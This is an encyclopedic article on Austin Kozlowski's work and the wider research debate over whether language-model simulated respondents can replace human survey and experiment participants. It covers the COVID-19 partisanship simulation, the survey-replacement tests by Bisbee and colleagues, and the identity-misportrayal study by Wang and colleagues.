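# Austin C. Kozlowski and the debate over replacing human participants with language models

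## What Kozlowski says language models can and cannot do as research subjects

Austin C. Kozlowski is a sociologist who uses computational methods to study culture and political opinion. Knowledge Lab's *Team* page lists him as assistant director and senior research associate of the group, which is at the University of Chicago. His main co-author is the sociologist James Evans, who directs the lab. Kozlowski has also written with Hyunku Kwon and Jacy Reese Anthis.

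Kozlowski and these colleagues argue that a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can stand in for people in some kinds of social research. This is attractive because surveys and experiments cost money, people who decline to take part differ from those who accept, and some populations cannot be reached. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Kozlowski and Evans co-wrote, puts the cost of simulating the data of most experiments in 2024 at tens of dollars. Researchers disagree about whether the simulated answers resemble those of the people they stand for, and about what evidence would show that they do.

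### From next-word prediction to a simulated respondent

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

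A continuation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as words are added. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the most likely four-word continuation of a sentence has a probability of 0.339 × 0.715 × 0.958 × 0.578, or 13.4%, while another natural continuation has a probability below 0.1%. The same opening can therefore lead to many different sentences, and a researcher who submits it 500 times gets a spread of answers. That spread comes from the model's probabilities for words, which Anthis and colleagues accept do not directly represent differences among people, so the answers are less like the results of 500 interviews than they seem.

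A simulated respondent is a language model that answers as if it were a person in a study. The researcher sets who is speaking with a persona prompt, an instruction or opening statement such as "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican," which makes some continuations more likely and others less so. Older text-analysis programs gave each word a single position in a space of meanings, so comparing two political camps meant training two separate programs. A large language model adjusts its representation of each word according to the surrounding words, so one model can hold many ways of speaking. The persona prompt selects among them, provided that the training text included enough writing by the group in question.

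Most people use language models as chatbots, which have undergone instruction tuning. This training turns a next-word predictor into a helpful, inoffensive assistant by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It makes simulation harder because real respondents hold views that developers would rather an assistant did not express, and a model that refuses to express those views cannot represent the people who hold them. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI released before this kind of tuning became standard, simply continued the text it received, so Kozlowski and colleagues considered it the more straightforward tool. Untuned models may not solve this problem, however. Anthis and colleagues report mixed results from a comparison of tuned and untuned versions, and note that developers do not give the public access to the untuned versions of most leading models.

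### The COVID-19 study

*In Silico Sociology* is the main empirical test of the method by Kozlowski and his co-authors. They wanted to know whether Americans split over COVID-19 because of what liberals and conservatives already believed or because party leaders took opposite sides. Ordinary surveys cannot separate the two explanations, since party leaders had begun to interpret the pandemic before pollsters could measure opinion without the leaders' influence, and nobody can now interview the public of 2019. The researchers used a simulation for this reason, and they say they would not need one if real data of that kind existed.

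The answer was less obvious beforehand than it looks now. Political psychologists have linked conservatism to aversion to threat and fear of contamination, and Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, so one might have expected conservatives to demand masks.

The authors used GPT-3 because its training text ended in October 2019, about three months before anyone detected the virus in the United States. Each prompt opened with a persona. The conservative persona stated an ideology, a party and a 2016 vote for Donald Trump, and called the Democrats a disaster for the country. The liberal persona followed the same pattern, with a vote for Hillary Clinton and the same criticism of the Republicans. The authors then added that a pandemic had become a major political issue and that there was controversy over a specific question, such as whether masks should be optional or mandatory.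 Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "I believe this is a", for GPT-3 to complete. The team covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and used each wording with both personas. They submitted each of the 358 resulting prompts 500 times, which produced 179,000 answers.

A second program scored each answer by converting it into a vector, a list of numbers that places phrases of similar meaning close together. It then measured whether the answer was closer to "good idea" or "bad idea", or to one or the other of another suitable pair of phrases. A regression for each wording compared the liberal scores with the conservative ones. The authors counted a forecast as correct if the difference between the two personas was in the same direction as the partisan gap in real surveys, whatever its size.

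Before turning to the pandemic, they tested the personas on 37 questions about older disputes, including abortion, gun control and immigration. On 35 of them, most wordings reproduced the known partisan difference. They are cautious about this check, because good results on familiar issues could not establish that the model would be accurate about the pandemic. Americans had written a great deal about abortion by 2019 but nothing about COVID-19, so the pandemic questions required the model to extend old patterns to a new case.

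On the pandemic questions, the simulated partisans matched the direction of the observed differences in 84% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The liberal persona was more favourable to vaccination, masks, mandates and business closures, while the conservative persona was more favourable to personal choice and ending mandates. The researchers also asked for reasons by adding "This is because" to selected answers, and sorted more than 4,500 of the resulting justifications by theme. The two personas differed in their trust in government and science and in how they weighed safety against freedom.

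The 84% figure supports the view that the partisan pattern was already latent in the political language of 2019. The extreme personas and the prompt's mention of a controversy both encouraged a split, but neither determined which side would favour masks. But a forecast counted as a success if it got the direction right, even if it got the size badly wrong. The figure therefore does not estimate how many conservatives would refuse a vaccine, or how much conservatives would differ among themselves. Bisbee and colleagues found simulated survey answers inadequate on this last point.

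In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) defend using simulations to measure aggregate structure, but call the evidence mixed on whether models reproduce individual thinking step by step. They cite the COVID-19 study as evidence that existing culture constrains how people respond to a new crisis. Kozlowski did not co-write that paper, but their view fits his 2024 work with colleagues, which measured a difference between groups.

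The model also made errors. Its conservative persona favoured requiring proof of vaccination for flights, bars and restaurants more than its liberal persona did, the reverse of what happened. The conservative persona was also more fearful of the virus. The justifications suggest that this second error arose because some liberal answers expressed confidence that government and science would handle the danger, while some conservative answers treated the virus as a foreign weapon. The results on school closures pointed in different directions depending on the wording.

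Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark the points where history departed from the course that earlier discourse implied, but they allow that the model may simply have been wrong. The study has no independent way to tell which explanation is correct. The model may have misjudged conservatives, or conservatives in 2019 may really have been disposed to fear a foreign virus until later events changed their response. Settling the question would require interviews with conservatives from that time, which nobody conducted.

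The authors acknowledge that the timing was also lucky, because a capable model happened to have training text that stopped just before an unprecedented event. They proposed that researchers deliberately train models on successive periods. Later work supports the idea and shows how demanding it is. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood and co-authors (2025) tentatively concluded that simulating historical views reliably may require training a model on period prose from the start. When they gave a modern model additional training, its imitations fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from authentic texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes models that learn only from historical documents, and reports that telling a present-day model to ignore later events does not reliably remove its knowledge of them. Repeating the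 COVID-19 study with a current chatbot that was merely told the year was 2019 would therefore be a much weaker test.

### Six weaknesses and their possible remedies

A year later, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) made the general case for the method and listed the obstacles to it in *Simulating Subjects*. They start from the observation that models learn the perspectives and linguistic styles of many social groups from online text. If so, researchers can use models to simulate culturally specific people and the interactions between them. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), who are critical of the approach, summarize the benefits Kozlowski and Evans see: researchers could study hard-to-reach populations and past or future attitudes, use questionnaires too long or complex for most people, and have larger samples than their budgets allow. They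 also mention new variants of studies like the Stanford prison experiment, which would raise ethical problems with real participants.

However, Kozlowski and Evans identify six characteristics of current models that are likely to make simulations less realistic: bias, uniformity, atemporality, disembodiment, linguistic cultures and alien intelligence. In their position paper, Anthis and colleagues discuss many of the same problems in practical detail and show how far the proposed remedies have progressed.

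The position paper defines bias as systematic inaccuracy in representing particular social groups, which differs from prejudice in the everyday sense. An accurate simulation of prejudiced people has to reproduce their prejudice, and a model that assumes as many female as male chief executives will misrepresent a population of executives that is about 90% male. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to state whether a given bias makes a simulation more or less accurate. They also recommend giving the model rich context about a person's background instead of a bare label, because a label such as "40-year old Hispanic man" may lead the model to draw on text about Hispanic men as well as text by them.

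Uniformity means that simulated answers vary less than those of the people they stand for. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment using a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus a bonus of 20 for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices ranged widely, with a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20. Possible remedies include prompts with much more detail about each individual, such as interview transcripts, and a higher "temperature", the setting that makes less probable words come up more often. Researchers can also use "steering vectors" to alter the model's internal numbers directly, though Anthis and colleagues advise caution with these until further validation.

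Atemporality means that a model does not live through events and change with them as a person does. Its training text stops at a fixed date and mixes many periods together. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide that cites Kozlowski and Evans on this point, gives the example of a model whose training ended just before a major social movement, so it cannot reflect the changes in attitude that followed. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving the model recent news articles along with the question. The COVID-19 study, by contrast, relied on the training text stopping at a fixed date.

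Disembodiment means lacking a body and sensory experience. Anthis and colleagues cite Kozlowski and Evans for the point that limited contact with the physical world, together with atemporality, gives models representations of space and time that do not match human ones. In 2024, Kozlowski and colleagues expected models that learn from images, video and other records of social life to extend what text alone can teach. Such training may help only in part. Guilbeault and colleagues point to evidence that systems with access to several kinds of media still process them in ways that differ qualitatively from human cognition.

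"Linguistic cultures" is the least self-explanatory of the six labels. It seems to mean that a model depends on the language communities whose writing it has learned from. According to the joint papers, a model can reproduce a group's way of speaking only if it has seen enough of that group's text, and what people write on the internet is an imperfect record of what they do elsewhere. The most relevant measure that Anthis and colleagues propose is additional training on human data from a wider range of people and tasks.

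Finally, alien intelligence is the possibility that a model gives humanlike answers through processes unlike a person's. In personality tests, models have reproduced broad patterns while failing on individual items, and have shown much stronger correlations between traits than people do. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss these differences. The proposed remedies are long-term: better theories of how models behave, repeated testing as models change, and interpretability research, which investigates what happens inside them.

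Kozlowski and Evans gave a longer list in the 2024 preprint, with nine such characteristics, including "social acceptability bias" and "poverty of sensory experience". They ended the preprint's abstract with a call for a research programme that keeps pace with technical progress. In the last sentence of the published abstract, they kept that call and added a warning that validation against human data "remains essential". Validation here means showing, by comparison with that data, that simulated answers can be trusted for a stated use.

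Even when a model passes a validation check, it is still unclear how far that result extends. Hullman and colleagues credit Kozlowski and Evans with a "validate-then-simulate" approach, in which a researcher compares the model with people in one setting and then relies on it in a related setting without human data. They object that agreement in the first setting cannot rule out systematic error in the second. The COVID-19 study had this structure, with 37 familiar questions as the check and the pandemic as the new setting. Unlike in the hardest cases, researchers could later compare the forecasts with surveys from the pandemic itself.

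### Pilot studies now, complete studies later

The position paper has eight authors, with Anthis first and Kozlowski fourth, and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Drawing on a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human data, they argue that simulation is a promising research method if researchers can overcome five challenges: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalization.

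Three of these correspond closely to items in *Simulating Subjects*. Diversity corresponds to uniformity, bias has the same name in both, and alienness covers alien intelligence and parts of atemporality and disembodiment. Sycophancy is the tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthis and colleagues cite a trust game in which GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do, and trusted them even more when told to, while human players did not. They attribute this to instruction tuning itself, so training that makes a model a better assistant may well make it a worse research subject. Generalization means staying accurate for populations, questions or situations on which nobody has checked the method. It matters most for discovery, because a simulation that works only where the human answer is already known adds little.

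Anthis and colleagues rank the possible uses by difficulty:

| Use | What the simulation would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Reveal flaws in a design and estimate effect sizes before a study with people | Now |
| Exploratory study | Suggest theories and possibilities for later research | Now |
| Exact replication | Raise or lower confidence in an existing human study | More ambitious |
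| Sensitivity analysis | Test whether a result survives different methodological choices | More ambitious |
| Complete study, possible with people | Replace human data that would be impractical to collect | As the challenges recede |
| Complete study, impossible with people | Examine, for example, a large-scale change of government policy | As the challenges recede |

The advice for now is that simulated pilot results should inform the choice of methods but not the conclusions about the research topic. Exploratory work is acceptable because a false lead does little harm if a study with people follows. Anthis and colleagues describe the results so far as limited, and they expect most researchers in the field to agree with them that models should not completely replace human participants.

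Kozlowski and his coauthors call all five challenges "tractable" and believe that wider use "may soon be possible" as models improve, partly because they expect AI systems to become more humanlike. There is some encouraging evidence for this, as models have predicted the average results of many survey experiments well. However, their own account of sycophancy gives a reason for doubt, since commercial developers improve models mainly for purposes other than simulation. A second hopeful argument is that simulations are cheap enough to be useful even when they are fairly inaccurate, because researchers can run many more of them and verify the results as they go. This argument depends mostly on the verification, because repetition averages out random error but doesn't correct a mistaken picture of a group that every run shares.

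The most ambitious use, simulating studies that are impossible to run with people, is also the hardest to reconcile with the warning in *Simulating Subjects*, because the results cannot be fully compared with human data. Anthis and colleagues propose partial validation, in which researchers test separate components of a large simulated system on real participants. Kozlowski and colleagues had gone further in 2024, writing that simulation may be "the best obtainable evidence" for some social phenomena where validation is impossible.

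## Can simulated answers replace a survey? The findings of Bisbee and colleagues

The COVID-19 study scored only which side of a dispute each simulated partisan took. Survey researchers usually want to know more, such as how strongly people feel, how much they disagree with one another, and which personal traits go with which opinions. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could provide this information. Its average answers came close to those of a real survey, but the researchers judged it unreliable for statistical inference.

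### ChatGPT in the place of 7,530 Americans

Bisbee and four other political scientists at Vanderbilt University compared ChatGPT with the 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey that asks people to rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", where 0 is cold, 50 is neutral and 100 is warm. For each of 7,530 respondents, the team wrote a persona prompt with the year and the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo then rated each of 16 groups 30 times from that person's perspective, which produced about 3.6 million ratings. The main comparison covers 11 of the groups.

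This should have been an easy test, because ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of American political writing and both survey years fell before its training text ended. The results were often worse when the team tried other surveys and other countries.

Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups kept roughly the same order from coldest to warmest. But the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from their average, was about 20 points, so a simulated average could fall within it and still be far from the human one. The match was poorer within each party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. These errors were 10 to 20 points, and combining the parties hid them. The simulation made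 the country look more hostile than it was.

The simulated answers also varied too little, most of all in ratings of racial and religious groups. In most analyses, the team averaged the 30 answers for each person, which would itself narrow the spread, but used only one answer per person to calculate uncertainty.

### Why the missing variation matters

Researchers planning an experiment need to know how many people to recruit, and the answer depends on how much people vary. A common rule for comparing two groups is

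n = 16σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. It gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose human answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, simulated answers have one of 10, and the researcher is looking for a difference of 5 points. The researcher would need 16 × 625 / 25 = 400 people per group, but would calculate only 16 × 100 / 25 = 64 from the simulated answers. A study with 64 real people per group would have only about a 20% chance of finding the difference. The observed gap would have to be almost 9 points to be statistically significant, so even a significant result would exaggerate the effect.

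Bisbee and colleagues asked how many partisans a researcher would need to show that the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party had grown since 2012. The gap had grown by 7.8 points in the ANES, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the ChatGPT data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need just 33 people based on the simulated data, but roughly 300 based on the human data. The smaller standard deviation alone makes the planned sample nearly four times too small, and the exaggerated change accounts for the rest of the shortfall.

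This is a problem for simulated pilot studies, which Anthis and colleagues, including Kozlowski, recommend partly for estimating effect sizes. A simulated pilot might still reveal a confusing question or a missing answer option, but a researcher who also used it to choose the sample size could end up with a study too small to detect the effect.

### Which traits go with which opinions

Political scientists often use regression to estimate how an opinion varies with one trait while holding others constant. Each trait gets a coefficient, such as the number of degrees by which women's ratings differ from those of otherwise similar men. Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each survey year, and compared the human and simulated coefficients. They found that 48% of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about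 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign.

The first figure is partly due to the size of the dataset, since even a modest discrepancy can be statistically significant with thousands of respondents. The reversed signs are a more serious problem, because a researcher could report that a trait is associated with warmer feelings towards a group when it is associated with colder feelings in the human data.

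ChatGPT reproduced the effect of ideology best. It got the general pattern for party right but made the effect too strong, and it did far worse on the other traits. When the team removed the political details from the prompts, errors rose sharply for the parties, ideological groups, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. Removing the demographic details instead hardly changed accuracy. ChatGPT's answers seem to have depended mainly on the persona's politics and little on its other details.

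These results are compatible with those of the COVID-19 study. Its personas differed in ideology and party, the two traits that ChatGPT handled best. Its scoring ignored the size of each gap, so exaggerating partisan differences would not hurt a simulation's score and might help it. The simulation would have been less likely to succeed if the researchers had asked how opinions on masks varied with income or marital status.

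In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between direction and size. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, along with each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. Before the 2026 survey began, they registered the model's predictions for 22 questions that the 2025 survey had not included, so it could not have memorized the answers. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the results were similar without them. The model got the direction of the difference between city and county residents right on 86% of the questions tested, and did equally well on the difference between Black and White residents. But it could rank the questions by the size of the difference only for city and county residents. It got the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives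 right just 52% of the time, though the two groups differed little on these mostly local matters.

### The same question, a different answer

Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the extreme ratings moved towards the middle. The coldest ratings rose more than the warmest fell. The researchers did not know why, but guessed that new training might have discouraged hostile answers. OpenAI promised access to the older version only until September, after which nobody outside the company could repeat the original study exactly.

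Small changes in the prompt also change the results. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in the same words, and changed only the order of the facts. Across 100 random orders, simulated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Although the standard deviation across runs was only about 4 points, a researcher who tries several prompts and reports one can choose among noticeably different results.

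### The reply: uniformity has causes that researchers can treat

Anthis and colleagues accept the evidence that simulated answers are narrowly distributed, but attribute the narrowness to how developers build models and how researchers use them. Next-word prediction favours common continuations, instruction tuning favours answers that many people like, and when a persona prompt gives few details, the model fills in the rest with what is typical of the group. If these are the causes, using models without instruction tuning, a higher temperature and more detailed prompts should each widen the distributions.

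Their example, the 11–20 money request game, shows why uniform answers can be a problem. The best reply to an opponent who picks 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Each choice therefore suggests how many steps ahead a player has reasoned, or expects the opponent to reason. Economists run the game to see how people differ in this respect, so a simulation in which nearly everyone chooses 19 or 20 misses the main result.

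Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning narrows the spread of simulated answers. Murthy and colleagues (2024) found in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* that this training reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. The ChatGPT results fit this finding, since answers varied least about racial and religious groups, about which developers especially discourage hostile remarks. But Bisbee and colleagues repeated parts of their study only with GPT-4 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, which are also tuned models, so they could not isolate the effect of tuning.

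In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed simulated answers from four earlier projects. In three of them, which used newer, tuned models, the typical spread was between 49% and 63% of the human one. In the fourth, the original GPT-3 answered four ANES questions with 99% of the human spread. Kozlowski and his colleagues used the same model family for the COVID-19 study. Tuning may have narrowed the spread, but the projects also asked different questions, and at least two of the first three used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

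Simulated answers can also have the right spread but be wrong for individual respondents. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted individual ANES respondents' answers slightly less accurately than a method that gave everyone the average human answer regardless of persona.

Temperature has a similar limit. Raising it to T replaces each next-word probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The answers are more varied, but their order stays the same at any temperature. If a model gives 19 a much higher probability than 17, the human median in the money request game, a higher temperature will produce more 17s but never make 17 more likely than 19. Added randomness unrelated to a respondent's traits also cannot correct a coefficient with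 the wrong sign.

Richer prompts have done better. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of retirement attitudes, compared simulated respondents built from survey answers with others built only from demographics. Those built from survey answers varied more on all four scales, and only they reproduced how three factors combined to affect the answers. But in the Baltimore study, simulated answers still varied too little with rich prompts. Even with 258 earlier answers per person, their variance averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for human answers. Asked how often they walked, 85% of the simulated residents chose "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. The low temperature of 0.3 may have contributed, but the study did not test the same prompts at a higher temperature.

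Bisbee and colleagues acknowledged that training a model on survey data might help. It did in Baltimore, where Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the answers of just 85 residents. The average variance rose to 0.09, and the model ranked the questions by their average answers about as well as before. Ahn and colleagues report a less successful case, in which another team fine-tuned the same model on people's earlier answers and then tested it on new studies. The spread of answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the typical error in a question's average grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The results may differ because the second model had to answer questions from quite different studies, while the Baltimore model stayed within one survey. If so, fine-tuning is most reliable where researchers already have closely related human data.

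### Have newer models solved the problem?

Anthis and colleagues also expect general progress in AI to help. Shor and colleagues saw little sign of this when they asked many models to predict the positions of more than 17,000 Americans on 30 policy questions. GPT-3.5 was right 69.9% of the time and the much later GPT-5 mini 70.5%. The best model reached 72.1%, while always guessing the majority position would have scored about 57%. The models relied heavily on party stereotypes, as ChatGPT had in the earlier study. Shor and colleagues' paper is an unfinished draft, with 18 models in its abstract and about 30 in its tables, and it mostly covers small or older systems. Ahn and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither distinguished between individuals better than GPT-4.1 did. Later models might do better, but these results show no steady trend that would support predicting it.

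Some problems would remain even if the answers varied enough. In *Machine Bias* (2025), Boelaert and colleagues asked models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the answers had low variance and a bias that changed from topic to topic. Researchers could measure a constant bias once and subtract it, but correcting one that changes with the topic requires new human data for each topic. The correlations between answers can also be wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

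The Baltimore results suggest that the method can already support a narrower use. The simulation ranked the 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual rankings. A researcher with too many draft questions could use it to drop those that nearly everyone would answer at one end of the scale. Without fine-tuning, the simulation could not reliably identify the questions on which people would vary most. Bafna and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use simulation to shortlist questions and then run the pilot with people, whose answers are still needed to estimate the averages, the variances and the size of any difference between groups.

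## Can a model speak for an identity group? The argument of Wang and colleagues

Survey researchers try to recruit representative samples partly because people's social position affects how they answer. A language model that replaces participants would have to reproduce that effect. In *Large language models cannot replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that the usual way of training models prevents them from doing so for groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also object on moral grounds, because others have historically spoken for many of these groups.

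### How training could distort a group's answers

Most online text carries no record of its author's race, gender or disability, though there are exceptions such as memoirs and articles signed with a distinctive name. A model therefore has little chance to learn how blind people, for example, write about ordinary subjects. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. Naming the group in a persona prompt can then lead to misportrayal, in which the model answers as outsiders describe the group rather than as its members speak. Asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, a model wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border, which a blind person is unlikely to say about policy. Wang and colleagues connect this with the history of autism, which outsiders have mostly described in medical terms, with few accounts by autistic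 people.

Flattening means losing the differences among people within one group. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, which they say rewards the likeliest answer. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One participant gave a more complicated account of identifying as transmasculine and using both "he" and "they". The researchers consider flattening especially harmful to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, such as Black people. It can also hide differences between subgroups, such as Black and White women.

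The loss function alone does not explain flattening, however. Suppose 60% of a group hold one view, 30% a second and 10% a third. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then

L = −(0.6 ln p₁ + 0.3 ln p₂ + 0.1 ln p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the model gives to the three views. A model that gives 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. One that exaggerates the majority and gives 90%, 8% and 2% has a loss of 1.21. Training therefore favours the true spread, provided that the text contains it and the model can tell whom it is imitating. Flattening is more likely to arise where those conditions fail, or from later steps such as instruction tuning.

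Essentializing means assuming that an identity label determines what a person thinks. It can occur even when a researcher adds identities to prompts only to get a wider range of ideas. GPT-4 produced phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when the prompt named a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when it named a White man. Wang and her co-authors fear that such answers make identities seem rigid and innate, and so exaggerate the differences people see between groups. They compare this to product design, where teams invent "user personas" to represent customers, and critics now recommend basing these on behaviour instead of demographics. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists essentializing identities among the errors that undermine the case for replacement.

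### The test with 3,200 participants

Wang and colleagues asked open-ended questions of 3,200 people and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members of the group, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each model.

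One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Others covered political topics such as immigration and gun regulation. The team also used two more constrained tasks, judging whether messages were toxic (only for race) and rewriting text in a more positive way (only for gender).

The researchers removed words that named the identity and measured how far the models' answers were from each set of human answers. One of their six measures was the Jaccard distance between two answers, A and B:

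d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One measure of the difference between answers was one minus the share of distinct words and word pairs they had in common. Other measures compared the answers' meanings, or their ratings on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues treated it as a sign of misportrayal when a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

On the question about life in America, all four models were closer to the outsiders on most measures for White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The pattern was weaker for women and White men. On political questions, it appeared for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but was weaker for White people. It did not appear in the toxicity and rewriting tasks, where naming an identity hardly changed the models' answers.

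The models therefore also misportrayed groups that are not marginalized. White authors may seldom mention their race, so much of the text that uses the label "White" may come from other people. When the researchers compared ratings of how hard life is for each racial group, outsiders overestimated the difficulty and the models overestimated it further. GPT-4 overestimated it more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

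These results are also limited because, for many identities, the answers of members and outsiders did not differ significantly, though the difference was clearer for Black people and Black women. If the two sets of human answers are nearly alike, it matters little which one a model is closer to.

The evidence of flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than group members on every question, by nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. But all four models had some form of instruction tuning, so the test cannot show whether the loss function or the tuning caused the flattening. The original GPT-3's survey answers varied nearly as much as people's, which is a reason to suspect the tuning.

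### Remedies that reduced the problems

The team replaced identity labels with names to reduce misportrayal, such as Ebony Washington for a Black woman and Connor Miller for a White man. Names generally brought the answers closer to those of group members, though not for Black men on Llama-2, and they helped less with White men and women. Anthis and colleagues, including Kozlowski, discuss the same technique but warn that names have other associations. Americans tend to assume that a person with a typically African American name is poorer and more likely to have a criminal record. Kozlowski and his coauthors suggest using a wide variety of names and adding personal details in realistic combinations.

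Raising the temperature did less to reduce flattening. At a setting of 1.4, GPT-4's vocabulary became as varied as people's, but only because its sentences had become nonsense. Its answers remained less varied than human ones on the three other measures.

Essentializing was easier to avoid. The researchers replaced demographic labels with invented biographies, personality types, political leanings and astrological signs. On every model, at least one alternative produced as wide a range of answers as the labels did. A researcher who wants only a variety of ideas can therefore leave the labels out.

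### Would an accurate simulation still be wrong?

Better models might improve the accuracy measured in these experiments, but Wang and colleagues also raise an objection that would still apply. It is strongest for questions such as what it is like to be a woman in technology, where they regard any answer from such a woman as valid because she has that identity. A model does not have it, so its answer lacks that validity even if it uses the same words a woman might have used. The harm they describe is epistemic injustice, which means treating people unfairly as sources of knowledge. They cite a warning that once people's votes are easy to predict, letting them decide elections for themselves may seem burdensome.

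The objection is weaker for political opinions, which identity influences but does not determine. It is weaker still for labelling messages as toxic. The researchers found little misportrayal in that task and accept that a model may sometimes do the labelling.

Hoda Heidari, who studies ethics and computing at Carnegie Mellon University, says in CMU's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies* that human participants contribute nuances that models cannot supply, "no matter how good the technology is." Unlike the objection about standing, this claim depends on a prediction about what future models will be able to do, so evidence could overturn it.

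### The reply from Kozlowski and his co-authors

Anthis and colleagues mainly answer the charge of inaccuracy. They distinguish between bias and prejudice. Under this distinction, a simulation of English people should reproduce any mistaken view the English hold of the French, but it fails if it gets the views of the English wrong. It also fails if it relies on an outdated stereotype, for example by making most American pharmacists men when about 60% are now women.

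This distinction does not rebut the charge of misportrayal, which is an error about the group being simulated. The two sides largely agree about this problem. The position paper accepts that a simulation can include more members of an underrepresented group and still make them all alike. It advises against using demographic labels alone, partly because instruction tuning may encourage a model to assume that everyone with a label belongs to the most common subgroup under that label.

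The position paper recommends interviews as an alternative, citing *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a model the transcript and asked it to answer other questions as that person. They have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

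With demographic details alone, the simulations matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews combined with survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the groups that the model predicted best and worst, in percentage points:

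| People grouped by | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The remaining gap for ideology matched the gap in people's own consistency over two weeks. But interviews alone did not significantly reduce the ideological gap, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 points compared with demographic details. The position paper cited the original study to claim that interviews reduce such disparities. The revised results support that claim only when the model also has survey answers.

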